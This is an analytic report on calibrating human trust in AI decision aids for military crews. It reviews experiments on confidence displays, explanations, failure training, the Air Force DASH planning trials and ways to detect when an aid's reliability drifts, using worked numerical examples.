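Even an accuracy figure that is correct for the present conditions doesn't show which labels are wrong. A confidence score can help if it is higher for labels that are more likely to be right, because the operator can then trust those labels more than others.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on this remedy. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed icing. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require opposite recovery actions, so a wrong diagnosis can make a stall worse. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy better,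 and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

This is better evidence than most because it involved experts and measured what they did as well as what they believed. But Wischnewski and colleagues note that the neural network the pilots believed they were using was a cover story. The researchers controlled both the aid's advice and the confidence scores it displayed, so the experiment shows what pilots can do with useful scores, but not whether a real neural network would produce them.

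Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested confidence scores that were accurate by design. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence that the image contained an enemy target. Of the images marked 75%, 50% and 25%, those percentages did contain a target. When the images were clear, students reported a target on about 18, 13 and 8 of every 24 images at the three levels, roughly in line with the scores.

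Spain and Bliss also found an effect that they considered a drawback and likened to automation bias. When images were poor, students reported a target on 81% of the empty images marked 75%, compared with 41% of those marked 25%. This difference doesn't show that the scores made their decisions worse, because people should report targets more readily when targets are more common. Only 6 of every 24 images marked 75% were empty, so students made about five false alarms per 24 images at the highest confidence and about seven at the lowest.

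The aid's reputation caused a clearer problem. Half the students heard that the aid was highly advanced and the other half that it was obsolete, although it gave both groups the same advice. When images were poor and the aid's confidence was 50%, the first group reported targets on about 16 of 24 images and the second on about 13. An army that calls an aid "expert" can likewise raise a crew's trust without making the aid more capable.

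Other results are mixed. Wischnewski and colleagues cite studies in which confidence displays improved calibration and performance, and another in which showing a model's probabilities did not help. Displays of uncertainty increased workload in some experiments but not in others. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* reports a study of a civilian decision aid. Without reliability indicators, users' confidence in their own predictions did not differ detectably between levels of reliability (*p* > 0.3). With indicators, it differed somewhat more (*p* = 0.09). The researchers took this as support for the indicators, but the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and comparing two *p*-values doesn't test whether the indicators made a difference.

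Designers can also show a cue only when someone seems to be relying on the aid too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada tested this with people looking for potholes, showing a cue when a participant relied on the system while its accuracy was low or ignored it while its accuracy was high. These participants did better than those who saw information about the system's performance all the time. Occasional cues might suit a busy crew, but the system needs a good estimate of its own current accuracy. In battle, an aid built with machine learning may lack that estimate when the crew most needs the cue.

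### Checking and adjusting a learned aid's scores

Engineers check a model's confidence scores by running it on pictures whose contents they know. They group its labels by score and count how many in each group are right. Suppose they run the imaginary aid on the makers' 1,000 images and, to keep the table short, it gives only three scores.

| Raw score | Clear view, correct | Snow, correct | New camouflage, correct | All, correct | Adjusted score |
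|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 490 of 500 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 60 | 546 of 600 (91%) | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 150 of 170 | 58 of 100 | 17 of 30 | 225 of 300 (75%) | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 60 | 3 of 10 | 54 of 100 (54%) | 0.55 |

The raw scores are too high. Labels scored 0.99 are right 91% of the time, and those scored 0.90 only 75%. Engineers often summarise such gaps with the *expected calibration error*, which weights each group's gap by its share of the images. Here it is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 6, or about 10 percentage points.

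A common correction is *temperature scaling*. For an aid with two possible labels, it turns the score *c* into odds, *c*/(1 − *c*), and raises those odds to the power 1/*T*. Engineers choose the temperature, *T*, that makes the scores best fit the results on pictures with known labels. In this example *T* is 2, so the correction takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The engineers should then test the correction on pictures they did not use to choose *T*.

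The correction affects decisions even though it changes none of the labels. An analyst who is right 80% of the time should follow labels that are more likely than that to be right. If he believes the raw scores, he follows the labels marked 0.99 and 0.90 and judges the rest himself, which gives 851 correct labels. If he uses the adjusted scores, he follows only the top group and gets 866 correct.

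Temperature scaling leaves the scores in the same order, so it can't help the analyst if the aid gives high scores to the wrong labels. Sixty vehicles with the new camouflage receive the top score, now 0.91, but only 20 of their labels are right. The top group still looks well calibrated because most of the labels on its other 540 images are right. If the enemy paints every vehicle this way, labels scored 0.91 will be right a third of the time.

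A change in the weather can make the correction inaccurate. In the January mix, with 70% of vehicles in snow, labels scored 0.91 would be right about 83% of the time and those scored 0.75 about 61%. Engineers could choose a separate scaling temperature for snow if they have enough snowy pictures and a way to tell the aid that it is snowing, but they can't do this for a condition nobody has noticed. The Air Force's experimental targeting program, whose confidence was 90% when its accuracy was about 25%, shows how large the gap between the two can become.

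People can sometimes tell that displayed figures are wrong. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which users who received false reliability information soon disregarded it and judged the system by the performance they saw. In another study they review, unreliable uncertainty cues led people to over-trust the system. The amount of feedback could explain the difference. A crew that never learns what its targets were cannot discover that identifications scored 0.91 are no longer right 91% of the time.

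With a fixed-rule aid, an engineer can often work out the uncertainty from the equipment. If a temperature sensor is accurate to within two degrees and the alarm sounds at 120, a reading of 121 leaves doubt about whether the temperature has reached 120, but a reading of 140 does not. This reasoning holds until the sensor fails. A learned aid's confidence score has no such basis outside the conditions in which someone has checked it.

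### Explaining the output

Designers also try to correct trust by having an aid explain its labels. An image classifier might highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced it, and a language model might write out reasons. A good explanation could improve resolution by helping people tell right labels from wrong ones.

Explanations help most when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help people otherwise to make better decisions than they would alone or by simply following the AI. When an aid suggests a route through a maze, for example, highlighting that route lets the person see at once whether it runs into a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that such explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where checking the answer unaided took a lot of effort.

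Identifying a vehicle is seldom like that. Suppose the imaginary aid labels a truck "military" and highlights the mud around its wheels. The analyst can see that mud is a poor reason and reject the label. But if the aid highlights the truck's square outline, the reason seems sensible, although many civilian trucks have the same outline. The analyst still has to identify the truck himself, and he may now be more inclined to accept the label. The highlighting is also only an estimate of what influenced the model, so the model may have relied on something else even when the explanation seems sensible.

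Written reasons can be even more persuasive. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into AI models' reasoning about moral situations. People tended to keep trusting the system if they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was faulty, and a confident tone made them less likely to notice the errors. A staff officer who already suspects that a building is a military target could just as easily accept a bad argument that confirms the suspicion.

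A study that measures only acceptance can't distinguish a helpful explanation from a merely persuasive one. In the earlier example, the analyst followed 108 of the aid's 120 right labels in snow and 48 of its 80 wrong ones. Suppose explanations raise these numbers to 114 and 72. He now accepts 93% of labels instead of 78%, and would probably report more trust, but his correct answers fall from 140 to 122. It is also unclear whether the extra detail that closed the gap between AI and human sources in the Israeli experiments was helpful or merely persuasive.

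*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) found this gap in much of the work it reviewed. Only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors. In that study, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's reliance fell less than their stated trust after errors. Another, by Shin, found that people trusted an AI more when its explanations fitted their own understanding. It included no system errors and did not test behaviour, so it shows that people accepted the AI more but does not show whether their trust was calibrated. Six studies are a small sample, but they illustrate how easily a buyer reading a manufacturer's trial could mistake greater acceptance for calibrated trust.

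The older experiments that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed also had conflicting results. Explaining individual answers had no effect on calibration in one study, while visual explanations helped in another. In a third, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable, perhaps because people had more errors to catch. Lai and Tan found that explanations helped less as the task became harder. This is discouraging for military use, since crews most want help with the pictures they find hard.

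Some designers have tried apologies and promises to restore trust after an error. The results are also mixed. In one study, these messages made a system seem more benevolent and honest without changing people's view of its ability. Raising trust this way can improve calibration only if the error had made people trust the system too little.

### Training with failures

Practice takes more time than a display, but it may change habits that a warning does not. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. All of them heard that the aid could fail, but only half saw it make wrong diagnoses during training.

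The researchers then recorded how much information each person looked up to verify a diagnosis. Most people checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. People who had experienced failures in training checked more, but the training did not eliminate the risk. The study was as small as the one on combat identification, but it measured checking directly, which can't be done by counting accepted labels.

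What a trainee learns from an aid's failures depends on whether the failures follow a pattern. Suppose a trainee practises with the imaginary aid on 20 pictures in clear view and 20 in snow, and finds out afterwards what each vehicle was. He will typically see one wrong label in clear view and eight in snow. He can learn to follow the aid in clear view and rely on his own eyes in snow. His trust becomes more specific as well as better calibrated, and he can apply the lesson to vehicles he has never seen.

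He learns much less from the errors in clear view. If nothing he can see distinguishes the 35 wrong labels from the 665 right ones, seeing more errors won't help him spot the next one. He may learn to check everything, which is useful if he has time and another source of information. The people in Bahner's experiment could look up the system's state for themselves, but an analyst who has only the picture the aid has already labelled may gain little by looking again. In heavy snow traffic, he would also have only about seven seconds for each flag.

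Training can also make trust worse. Rare failures take a long time to teach, since a trainee who sees 20 clear pictures has about a 36% chance of seeing no wrong label. Trainers may therefore stage extra failures. If they make 5 of the 20 labels wrong, the trainee could reasonably conclude that the aid is right 75% of the time in clear view. An analyst who is right 80% of the time would then ignore the aid on clear pictures and lose about 15 correct labels in every 100. Trainers can reduce this danger by telling trainees how often the failures really happen, so that the exercise teaches them how to check the aid without misleading them about its record.

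With a fixed-rule aid, trainers can demonstrate the cause of a failure by switching off a friend's transponder and showing that the rifle aid reports "unknown". They can be confident that the next dead transponder will produce the same result. With a learned aid, they can show only failures that somebody has already found, and retraining the aid may remove those failures or create others. If the new camouflage isn't in the training pictures, even an excellent course won't prepare the crew for it.

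General lessons about how an aid works don't replace this practice. Wischnewski and colleagues cite one study in which explaining a system's answers to people helped more than teaching them how it worked, and others in which calibration improved after a training phase or when people had to assess the system critically. A crew could combine these methods by practising on the aid's past errors and writing down, before seeing the correct answer, whether they would follow each label and why.

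### How far to trust the intervention studies

Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 publications on attempts to calibrate people's trust. They included only work that compared trust in some way with what the system could do, which is the more relevant part of the research, but none of the studies took place in the field. Only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts, while 29 recruited students, and nearly all the online studies used paid volunteers.

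The measurements are a bigger weakness, since the usual comparison of trust in a reliable and an unreliable system can make a harmful remedy look successful. Suppose a system is 60% reliable in snow, and a display raises the crew's estimate of its reliability from 75% to 85% in snow and from 80% to 97% in clear view. The crew now overestimates the system in snow by 25 points instead of 15, yet the display would seem to have worked because the difference between the two estimates has grown from 5 points to 12. Only 18 of the 96 publications compared people's reliance with an ideal, which could have revealed this error.

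Questionnaires are also a poor substitute for watching what trained people do. A report by the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, USAARL, found that aviators' stated trust was not enough to predict their use of automation, and that they complied more when their mental workload was higher. A confidence display that takes effort to read could therefore make pilots comply more by adding to their workload, even if it left their trust unchanged.

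It is also hard to tell how many of these results apply to aids built with machine learning. Wischnewski and colleagues found that most publications did not explain what technology the system used. Five used machine learning and eight specifically mentioned AI, while in others the researchers simulated the automation. Their search ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it leaves out almost all research on people working with current language models.

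These weaknesses affect some remedies more than others. Briefings and confidence displays have some support from experiments that measured behaviour, including the one with instructor pilots. Failure training has a plausible mechanism and direct evidence that people check more, but the sample was small. The evidence for explanations is weakest, because the results conflict and many studies measured only acceptance.

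An army can't assume that a remedy will have the same effect on its own crews, since one study in the review found that experts were generally less willing than lay people to rely on automation. A warning that stops students from accepting too many labels could lead experienced analysts to reject an aid that performs better than they do. Before issuing the warning to everyone, the army could give it to a random half of its crews and count how many right and wrong labels each half accepts.

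## Keeping trust accurate when reliability shifts between tasks and over time

Displays and training can match a crew's trust in an automated aid to its reliability only for tasks and conditions that have been tested. After testing, the crew will try the aid on new tasks, the weather and the enemy will change, and the makers will issue new versions. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the crew can predict where the aid will fail and whether they would notice if it became less reliable.

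### Generalising from one task to another

People judge each other's abilities by generalising from one task to similar ones. A sergeant who sees a new lookout recognise a half-hidden truck expects him to recognise one in plain view, and is nearly always right. Machine-learning aids often don't fit this pattern, because an aid that handles a hard case may still fail on an easier one that looks much the same to a person.

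Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. They asked online volunteers how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. They estimated that people had a 46% chance of changing their minds after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after seeing a right one.

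Some of the new expectations were badly wrong. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly calculated a quantity in an economics problem but got a basic sum wrong. It also gave the right answer to a question about football players swapping positions, then the wrong answer to an almost identical one. People who saw the correct answers became more confident that Llama-2 could answer the questions it went on to get wrong.

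A more capable model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and a user who discovers this will give it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees it solve the harder problems may assume it can do all mathematics, and will then get wrong answers that the first model's user avoids.

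To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a program to predict people's expectations and compared its predictions with answers from eight models. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the expected chance of a right answer, each answer scores

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

The weight *α* measures how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. Someone who relies on a model only when at least 90% sure it is right has an *α* of 9, as does the imaginary crew when a wrong strike counts nine times as heavily as a right one. GPT-4 had the best score at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while a small model called Alpaca scored 0.392.

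That difference is slight and doesn't mean that GPT-4's users would encounter more errors. At such a strict threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions a model gets wrong, rather than on how many it gets wrong. All eight models are also out of date. The study is better evidence about people's habits than about which model to buy, though Vafa and colleagues expect that those habits may also change as people learn more about the models.

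### The consultants' experiment

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe a "jagged" frontier between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, which is now the best-known name for this unevenness. They argue that tasks on either side can look equally hard to a person. The journal article appeared in March 2026, but the experiment dates from 2023, when they released a working paper on it.

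The researchers randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants who had GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Their work was also better, and those who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved the most.

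Another task asked the consultants to choose a strategy for a company's brands by combining a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed an important clue in the notes. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction. Learning how to get answers from the model may have made people more confident in it without teaching them where it fails.

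A military staff could easily meet the same problem. An officer might find that a language model summarises supply reports very well, and then ask it which road a convoy should take. The distances are in a table, but only a remark in a patrol's report indicates that a bridge is down. If the model misses the remark, its answer will look as good as the summaries did.

The experiment shows that experienced people can fail to notice where the frontier lies in their own field, but not how often they would meet tasks beyond it, because the researchers deliberately chose one case that GPT-4 would get wrong. A current model might well find the clue, so an assessor shouldn't use the 2023 percentages to predict how officers would do with a newer model.

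### What language models know and what users think they know

A user who can't predict which tasks a model will fail might still recognise a bad answer when they read it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people in the United States. In the main comparison, people read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the chance the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to the answer, which users don't normally see.

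They measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They also used *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

AUC corresponds to what forecasters call resolution. The imaginary crew that expects 82.5% in every condition has an AUC of 0.5, counting ties as half. A crew that recognises snow but not the new camouflage scores 0.66, and one that knows the accuracy in every condition scores 0.82. But the crew that says 84% in clear view, 80% in snow and 78% for the camouflage also scores 0.82, because AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. AUC therefore can't detect poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, where trust changes too little as capability changes.

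The users did badly on both measures. Their AUC was about 0.59 or 0.60 with each of the three models, while the models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Users also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on multiple-choice questions. The overestimate may be larger than in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

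Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People who thought they knew a subject well were no better than others at judging the model's answers on it.

Matching the wording to the model's internal probability narrowed both gaps. The researchers estimated this from cases in which people happened to see suitable wording, so it still needs a direct trial. The matched wording didn't improve the answers people chose. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps a crew only if they have another way to find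 the right answer, such as a second sensor or a colleague who knows the area.

More recent evidence suggests that models still have trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies from 2024 and 2025 and finds that the AUC of models' confidence mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time can cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but only if it also discards more than half of its right ones. For every 1,000 answers, a staff would lose more than 375 correct ones. These figures measure the performance of models, not whether users have become better at noticing errors since Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

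### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force tested AI-generated plans in Las Vegas in 2025, in a series of three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams built tools that suggested actions to battle managers, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working without the tools.

| Round | Task | Software | People | Quality |
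|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Battle-management decisions | Seven times as fast as people | – | No more mistakes than people |
| July | Matching weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in 16 minutes | "On par" with people |
| September | Plans involving several kinds of forces | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% usable, people 48% |

The April figures and July speeds come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In that article, Major General Robert Claude said that the software's options in July "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that its errors were subtle. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A planner who has read nine sensible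 options could easily assume that the tenth accounts for the weather.

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's official account of the July round, says the software was about as accurate as people. This is compatible with Claude's remarks if people's options were flawed about as often as the software's. But two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, as in one case the department mentions, 90 of every 300 would be invalid. A planner who spent 30 seconds checking each of the 300 would need two and a half hours for a single problem.

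The September figures come from the Air Force's own report, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The task had changed since July from choosing a weapon to planning a whole operation, which makes the apparent large improvement hard to interpret. The human planners were also at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the problems lay outside their normal training and that they had an hour to solve them (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reworked the briefing documents and spreadsheets so that its software could read them.

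The 97% is also the best result among seven teams' tools, while the 48% describes people's typical work. Henley doesn't say how many plans the judges scored or how the other tools did. If every tool's true rate of usable plans were 85%, and the judges had scored 30 plans from each, the best tool would typically have scored about 93% by luck alone.

Weather is another reason the 97% doesn't prove that the developers had fixed the July errors. Henley reports that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. A tool that still proposed infrared weapons on cloudy days could therefore have done well in September.

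Participants' trust in the tools rose during the September round. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen had been sceptical, but said her trust increased because some of the output amounted to "about 80% solutions". Her description suits someone who treats a plan as a draft to correct. Henley doesn't report which tools the participants used or how many of the remaining faults they found, so it is unclear whether their trust became more accurate. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

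The Air Force has run further trials. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in one of them. An assessor would also need to know how many of those decisions were sound and whether people could tell which ones weren't.

### The same aid after the mix of vehicles changes

An aid can become less reliable for its crew when conditions change, even if nobody has altered it and the crew still uses it for the same job. Suppose the imaginary aid now meets 300 vehicles in clear view, 500 in snow and 200 with the new camouflage, instead of 700, 200 and 100. The analyst is still right 80% of the time in every condition.

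| Policy | Correct in the old mix | Correct in the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow the aid | 800 | 800 |
| Always follow it | 825 | 665 |
| Follow it except in snow | 865 | 765 |
| Follow it only in clear view | 905 | 845 |

An analyst who recognises only snow used to gain 65 correct labels by working with the aid, but now loses 35. Camouflage used to appear on one in eight of the vehicles without snow and now appears on two in five, so the aid's accuracy on those vehicles has fallen from 88% to 73%. His rule is still to follow the aid on them. The extra snow isn't the cause of the loss, because he sees it and judges the vehicles with snow himself.

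The user's trust was accurate when he formed it, and he has done nothing different since. He could correct it by learning what some of the vehicles really were, but he would need many results. Even in the old mix, about one label in eight was wrong on vehicles without snow, so he would learn almost nothing from one more wrong label. With a fixed-rule aid, one failure can be enough to correct his trust if the cause is obvious, such as a dead transponder.

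### How trust moves after successes and failures

People's trust usually falls more after a failure than it rises after a success, as earlier experiments found, and Vafa and colleagues' volunteers also reacted more often to wrong answers. A simple model shows how this affects the analyst. Suppose he learns the truth about every vehicle. After each right label, his expectation moves 1% of the way towards 100, and after each wrong one it moves 2% of the way towards zero. If the aid is right with probability *r*, his expectation settles where the rises and falls balance, at

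*r* / (*r* + 2(1 − *r*)).

In the old mix, the aid is right on 88% of vehicles without snow, but the analyst reacts strongly to its failures, so his expectation settles at about 79%. That is just below his own accuracy of 80%, so he stops following the aid and loses the 65 labels it was gaining him. In the new mix, his expectation falls to about 57%, and his strong reaction protects him from following an aid that has got worse. The same reaction can therefore hurt or help his results, depending on how well the aid is doing, and he can't know beforehand which case he will face.

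How strongly he reacts to each label also matters. If each right or wrong label moves his expectation by 1%, his expectation takes about 77 labels after the change to fall from 88% to below 80%. If each label moves it by 5%, it takes about 15, but chance runs of wrong labels would then sometimes push it below 80% when nothing had changed.

These figures assume he learns what every vehicle was. If he finds out about only one vehicle in 20, he will need about 1,500 vehicles to get 77 results. The vehicles he hears about may also be unrepresentative, since a crew is more likely to learn the truth about one it stopped or attacked than about one it let pass. The crew may then hear about many false alarms and almost none of the vehicles the aid missed.

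### Why steady reliability weakens monitoring

A crew can learn from an automation failure only if it notices the failure. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how well people monitor automation for failures while doing other work. People caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. The researchers presented the results as the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance.

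People with other work to do can miss a large share of an automated system's failures. In a questionnaire study by the same three researchers, even the better-performing group missed nearly half of them when the system's reliability was constant.

Looking away from a reliable aid can be sensible, though. In clear view, the analyst has to check an average of 20 of the imaginary aid's labels to find one error. If the aid were right 99.5% of the time, he would have to check 200. An analyst who also has a radio to answer and a second screen to watch could reasonably attend to those instead. Before calling him complacent for missing a failure, an assessor should ask what else he had to do and how often a careful person would have checked.

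A long period of good results gives a user reason to trust the aid, so he sensibly checks fewer of its labels, but this also keeps him from noticing a change. After months at 95% accuracy, he may be checking so few that the aid could fall to 75% without his finding out.

Parasuraman and colleagues' result for people with a single task suggests that one remedy is to make checking someone's only job for part of a shift. That period would probably have to be short, because watching a system that hardly ever fails is dull, as the Patriot crews' work showed.

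### When the makers update the aid

Updates can immediately make a crew's experience out of date. The Department of War reports that in the Air Force's July experiment, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%. After that change, a planner used to rejecting three options in ten would have been far too suspicious, and one who had learned which kinds of option usually failed might have kept looking for the wrong faults.

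An update can also make an aid more accurate overall while causing its crew to perform worse. Suppose the makers retrain the imaginary aid with more snowy pictures. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 90% in snow, falls from 95% to 90% in clear view, and stays at 40% against the new camouflage. On the original 1,000 images, it now labels 850 correctly instead of 825, so the makers can truthfully advertise it as more accurate.

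The analyst who ignores the aid in snow drops from 865 correct labels to 830, because the new version is worse in clear view and he doesn't use it in snow, where it is better. If he learns to follow it everywhere, he reaches 850, which is 15 fewer than before. The retraining mostly improved the aid in a condition where he was already right 80% of the time without it. Before accepting an update, a buyer should therefore work out how well the crew will perform with it, as well as how well the aid performs alone.

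The makers of a fixed-rule aid can list the rules they have changed, and a crew can work out from the list what to expect. Makers who retrain a learned aid can say which pictures they added, but the retraining may also change how the aid labels unrelated pictures. Some language models run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier may be able to change them without the crew installing anything.

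Armed forces also want to update software more often. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later round in which a government-owned program let competing companies' tools run in the same test environment. Officials hope to deliver new software in a fast, repeatable cycle. This should make it easier to replace a bad tool, but if the screen looks the same afterwards, a crew may transfer its trust in the old tool to one it has never used.

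### Spot checks, drift alarms and retests

A unit can find out in several ways whether an aid is still as reliable as its crew believes. The most direct is a spot check, in which someone establishes what a random sample of vehicles actually were and counts how many the aid labelled correctly.

Small samples often miss a fall in accuracy. Suppose a unit checks 20 labels a week on vehicles without snow and raises the alarm if six or more are wrong. While the aid is right 88% of the time, the unit will have a false alarm about one week in 40. If accuracy falls to 73%, the unit has only a 46% chance of detecting the fall in a given week. If it checked 100 labels a week and raised the alarm at 19 errors, it would have about the same rate of false alarms and a 97% chance of detecting the fall. But someone would have to find out what all 100 vehicles were, which may be slow, dangerous or impossible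 in war.

A random sample also shows that the aid has become worse, but not on which kinds of vehicle. The checker has to look for something the mislabelled vehicles have in common, such as their paint. If a failure affects only one vehicle in 500, even 100 random checks will usually miss it.

The unit can get a warning earlier and with less work by counting how often the analyst and the aid disagree, because nobody has to find out what the vehicles were. This requires the analyst to answer before seeing the aid's label. If their errors are independent within each condition, they disagree on 27% of vehicles without snow in the old mix and 36% in the new one. But the count doesn't show which of them is wrong. It would rise just as much if tiredness lowered the analyst's accuracy from 80% to about 68%, and it may not rise at all if the new camouflage fools him as well.

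A *drift alarm* is a program that compares an aid's current inputs or outputs with earlier ones. It might measure the brightness of the pictures or count how many labels get a high confidence score. In the makers' test, the imaginary aid gave its top score of 0.99 to 60% of its labels. If it still scores each condition the same way, that share falls to 43% in the new mix of conditions, so an alarm would probably sound.

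An alarm based on the aid's confidence scores would sound mainly because of the snow, which the analyst can see for himself. It would very likely miss the new camouflage paint, which is causing labeling errors, because the aid is nearly as confident about the camouflaged vehicles as about the others. On vehicles without snow, the share of top scores falls only from 70% to 67%. An alarm that compared the pictures themselves might react to the new paint, but it might also react to a new camera that doesn't affect the aid's accuracy. If that happened often, the crew would learn to ignore the alarm.

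Retesting is the obvious check after an update. If the developers or the army have kept a set of pictures with known contents, they can run the old and new versions on it in minutes and list every label that changed. For the imaginary aid's 1,000 images, this would show 35 fewer correct labels on the clear-view images, despite the overall gain of 25. The result is misleading if the developers used those pictures for the retraining. It also covers only the conditions in the set, which soon goes out of date if nobody adds pictures from the field. An army that retests only after updates would also have missed the change in the mix, because the aid stayed the same.

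Language models are harder to retest than image classifiers. An image label is simply right or wrong, but an expert may have to read a whole plan to judge it, so retesting a tool that writes 6,000 plans an hour means judging a sample of them. A model may also answer differently when a user rephrases a question, so good answers to a stored list of questions are weaker evidence of reliability than correct labels on stored pictures.

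Someone then has to tell the crew what to do differently. After the imaginary update, a notice that the aid's overall accuracy had risen from 82.5% to 85% would give the analyst no reason to change what he does. He needs to be told that the new version is right 90% of the time in snow, where he has been ignoring it, and that he should now follow it there. The fall from 95% to 90% in clear view doesn't change what he should do when sorting pictures for an archive, because 90% is still better than his own 80%, but it matters to a commander who will strike only when a label is more than 90% likely to be right.

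## Choosing between calibrated trust and other standards

Calibrated trust could be the wrong standard for an army to require, even if its crews' trust stays in line with an aid's reliability through every update. Some researchers think that calibration ignores how people and machines adjust to each other, that soldiers can't achieve it with weapons that adapt, or that it doesn't suit aids that write plans. In official texts, the standard is mostly confidence, human judgement or training instead. A reviewer has to decide which of these standards to require and what evidence would show that a unit has met it.

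### Automation that responds to its crew

John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review that did much to establish calibration as a goal, has since criticised it. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2021) argue that designers should support a process of trusting, rather than try to maximise or calibrate trust. They propose doing this through *responsivity*, the automation's capacity to respond to the people working with it. They think research on calibration has concentrated on how automation influences people and neglected how people can influence automation. They expect that, as automation becomes more capable, its ability to respond and to resolve conflicting goals will matter more to designers than reliability and reliance.

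Suppose the imaginary vehicle aid also steers the camera, and the crew is hiding beside a road. The makers set the aid to label as many vehicles as possible, so it keeps swinging the camera. This movement may give the crew away. If the crew can't change this behavior, it will probably switch the aid off, however accurate it thinks the labels are. A responsive aid would let the crew put concealment first, follow that setting, and show how many vehicles it would miss with the camera still. The crew would then use the aid again, even though its opinion of the labels hadn't changed.

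Responsivity could also improve the labels. On the makers' 1,000 images, an analyst who recognises snow but not the new camouflage can get at most 865 right. If he answers before seeing the aid's labels, and his errors are independent of the aid's, the two will disagree on 56% of the camouflaged vehicles but 23% of those in clear view. An aid that recorded his answers might detect that the disagreements clustered on one paint pattern and leave those vehicles to him. He would then get 905 right, even if he never learned to recognise the new camouflage.

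An aid that adjusts to its crew is hard to place on Lee and See's graph, which plots trust against a capability that doesn't depend on who uses the aid. This aid's capability depends partly on what the crew does, so two crews could see different reliability from the same aid, and a calibration score from the morning might not hold in the afternoon.

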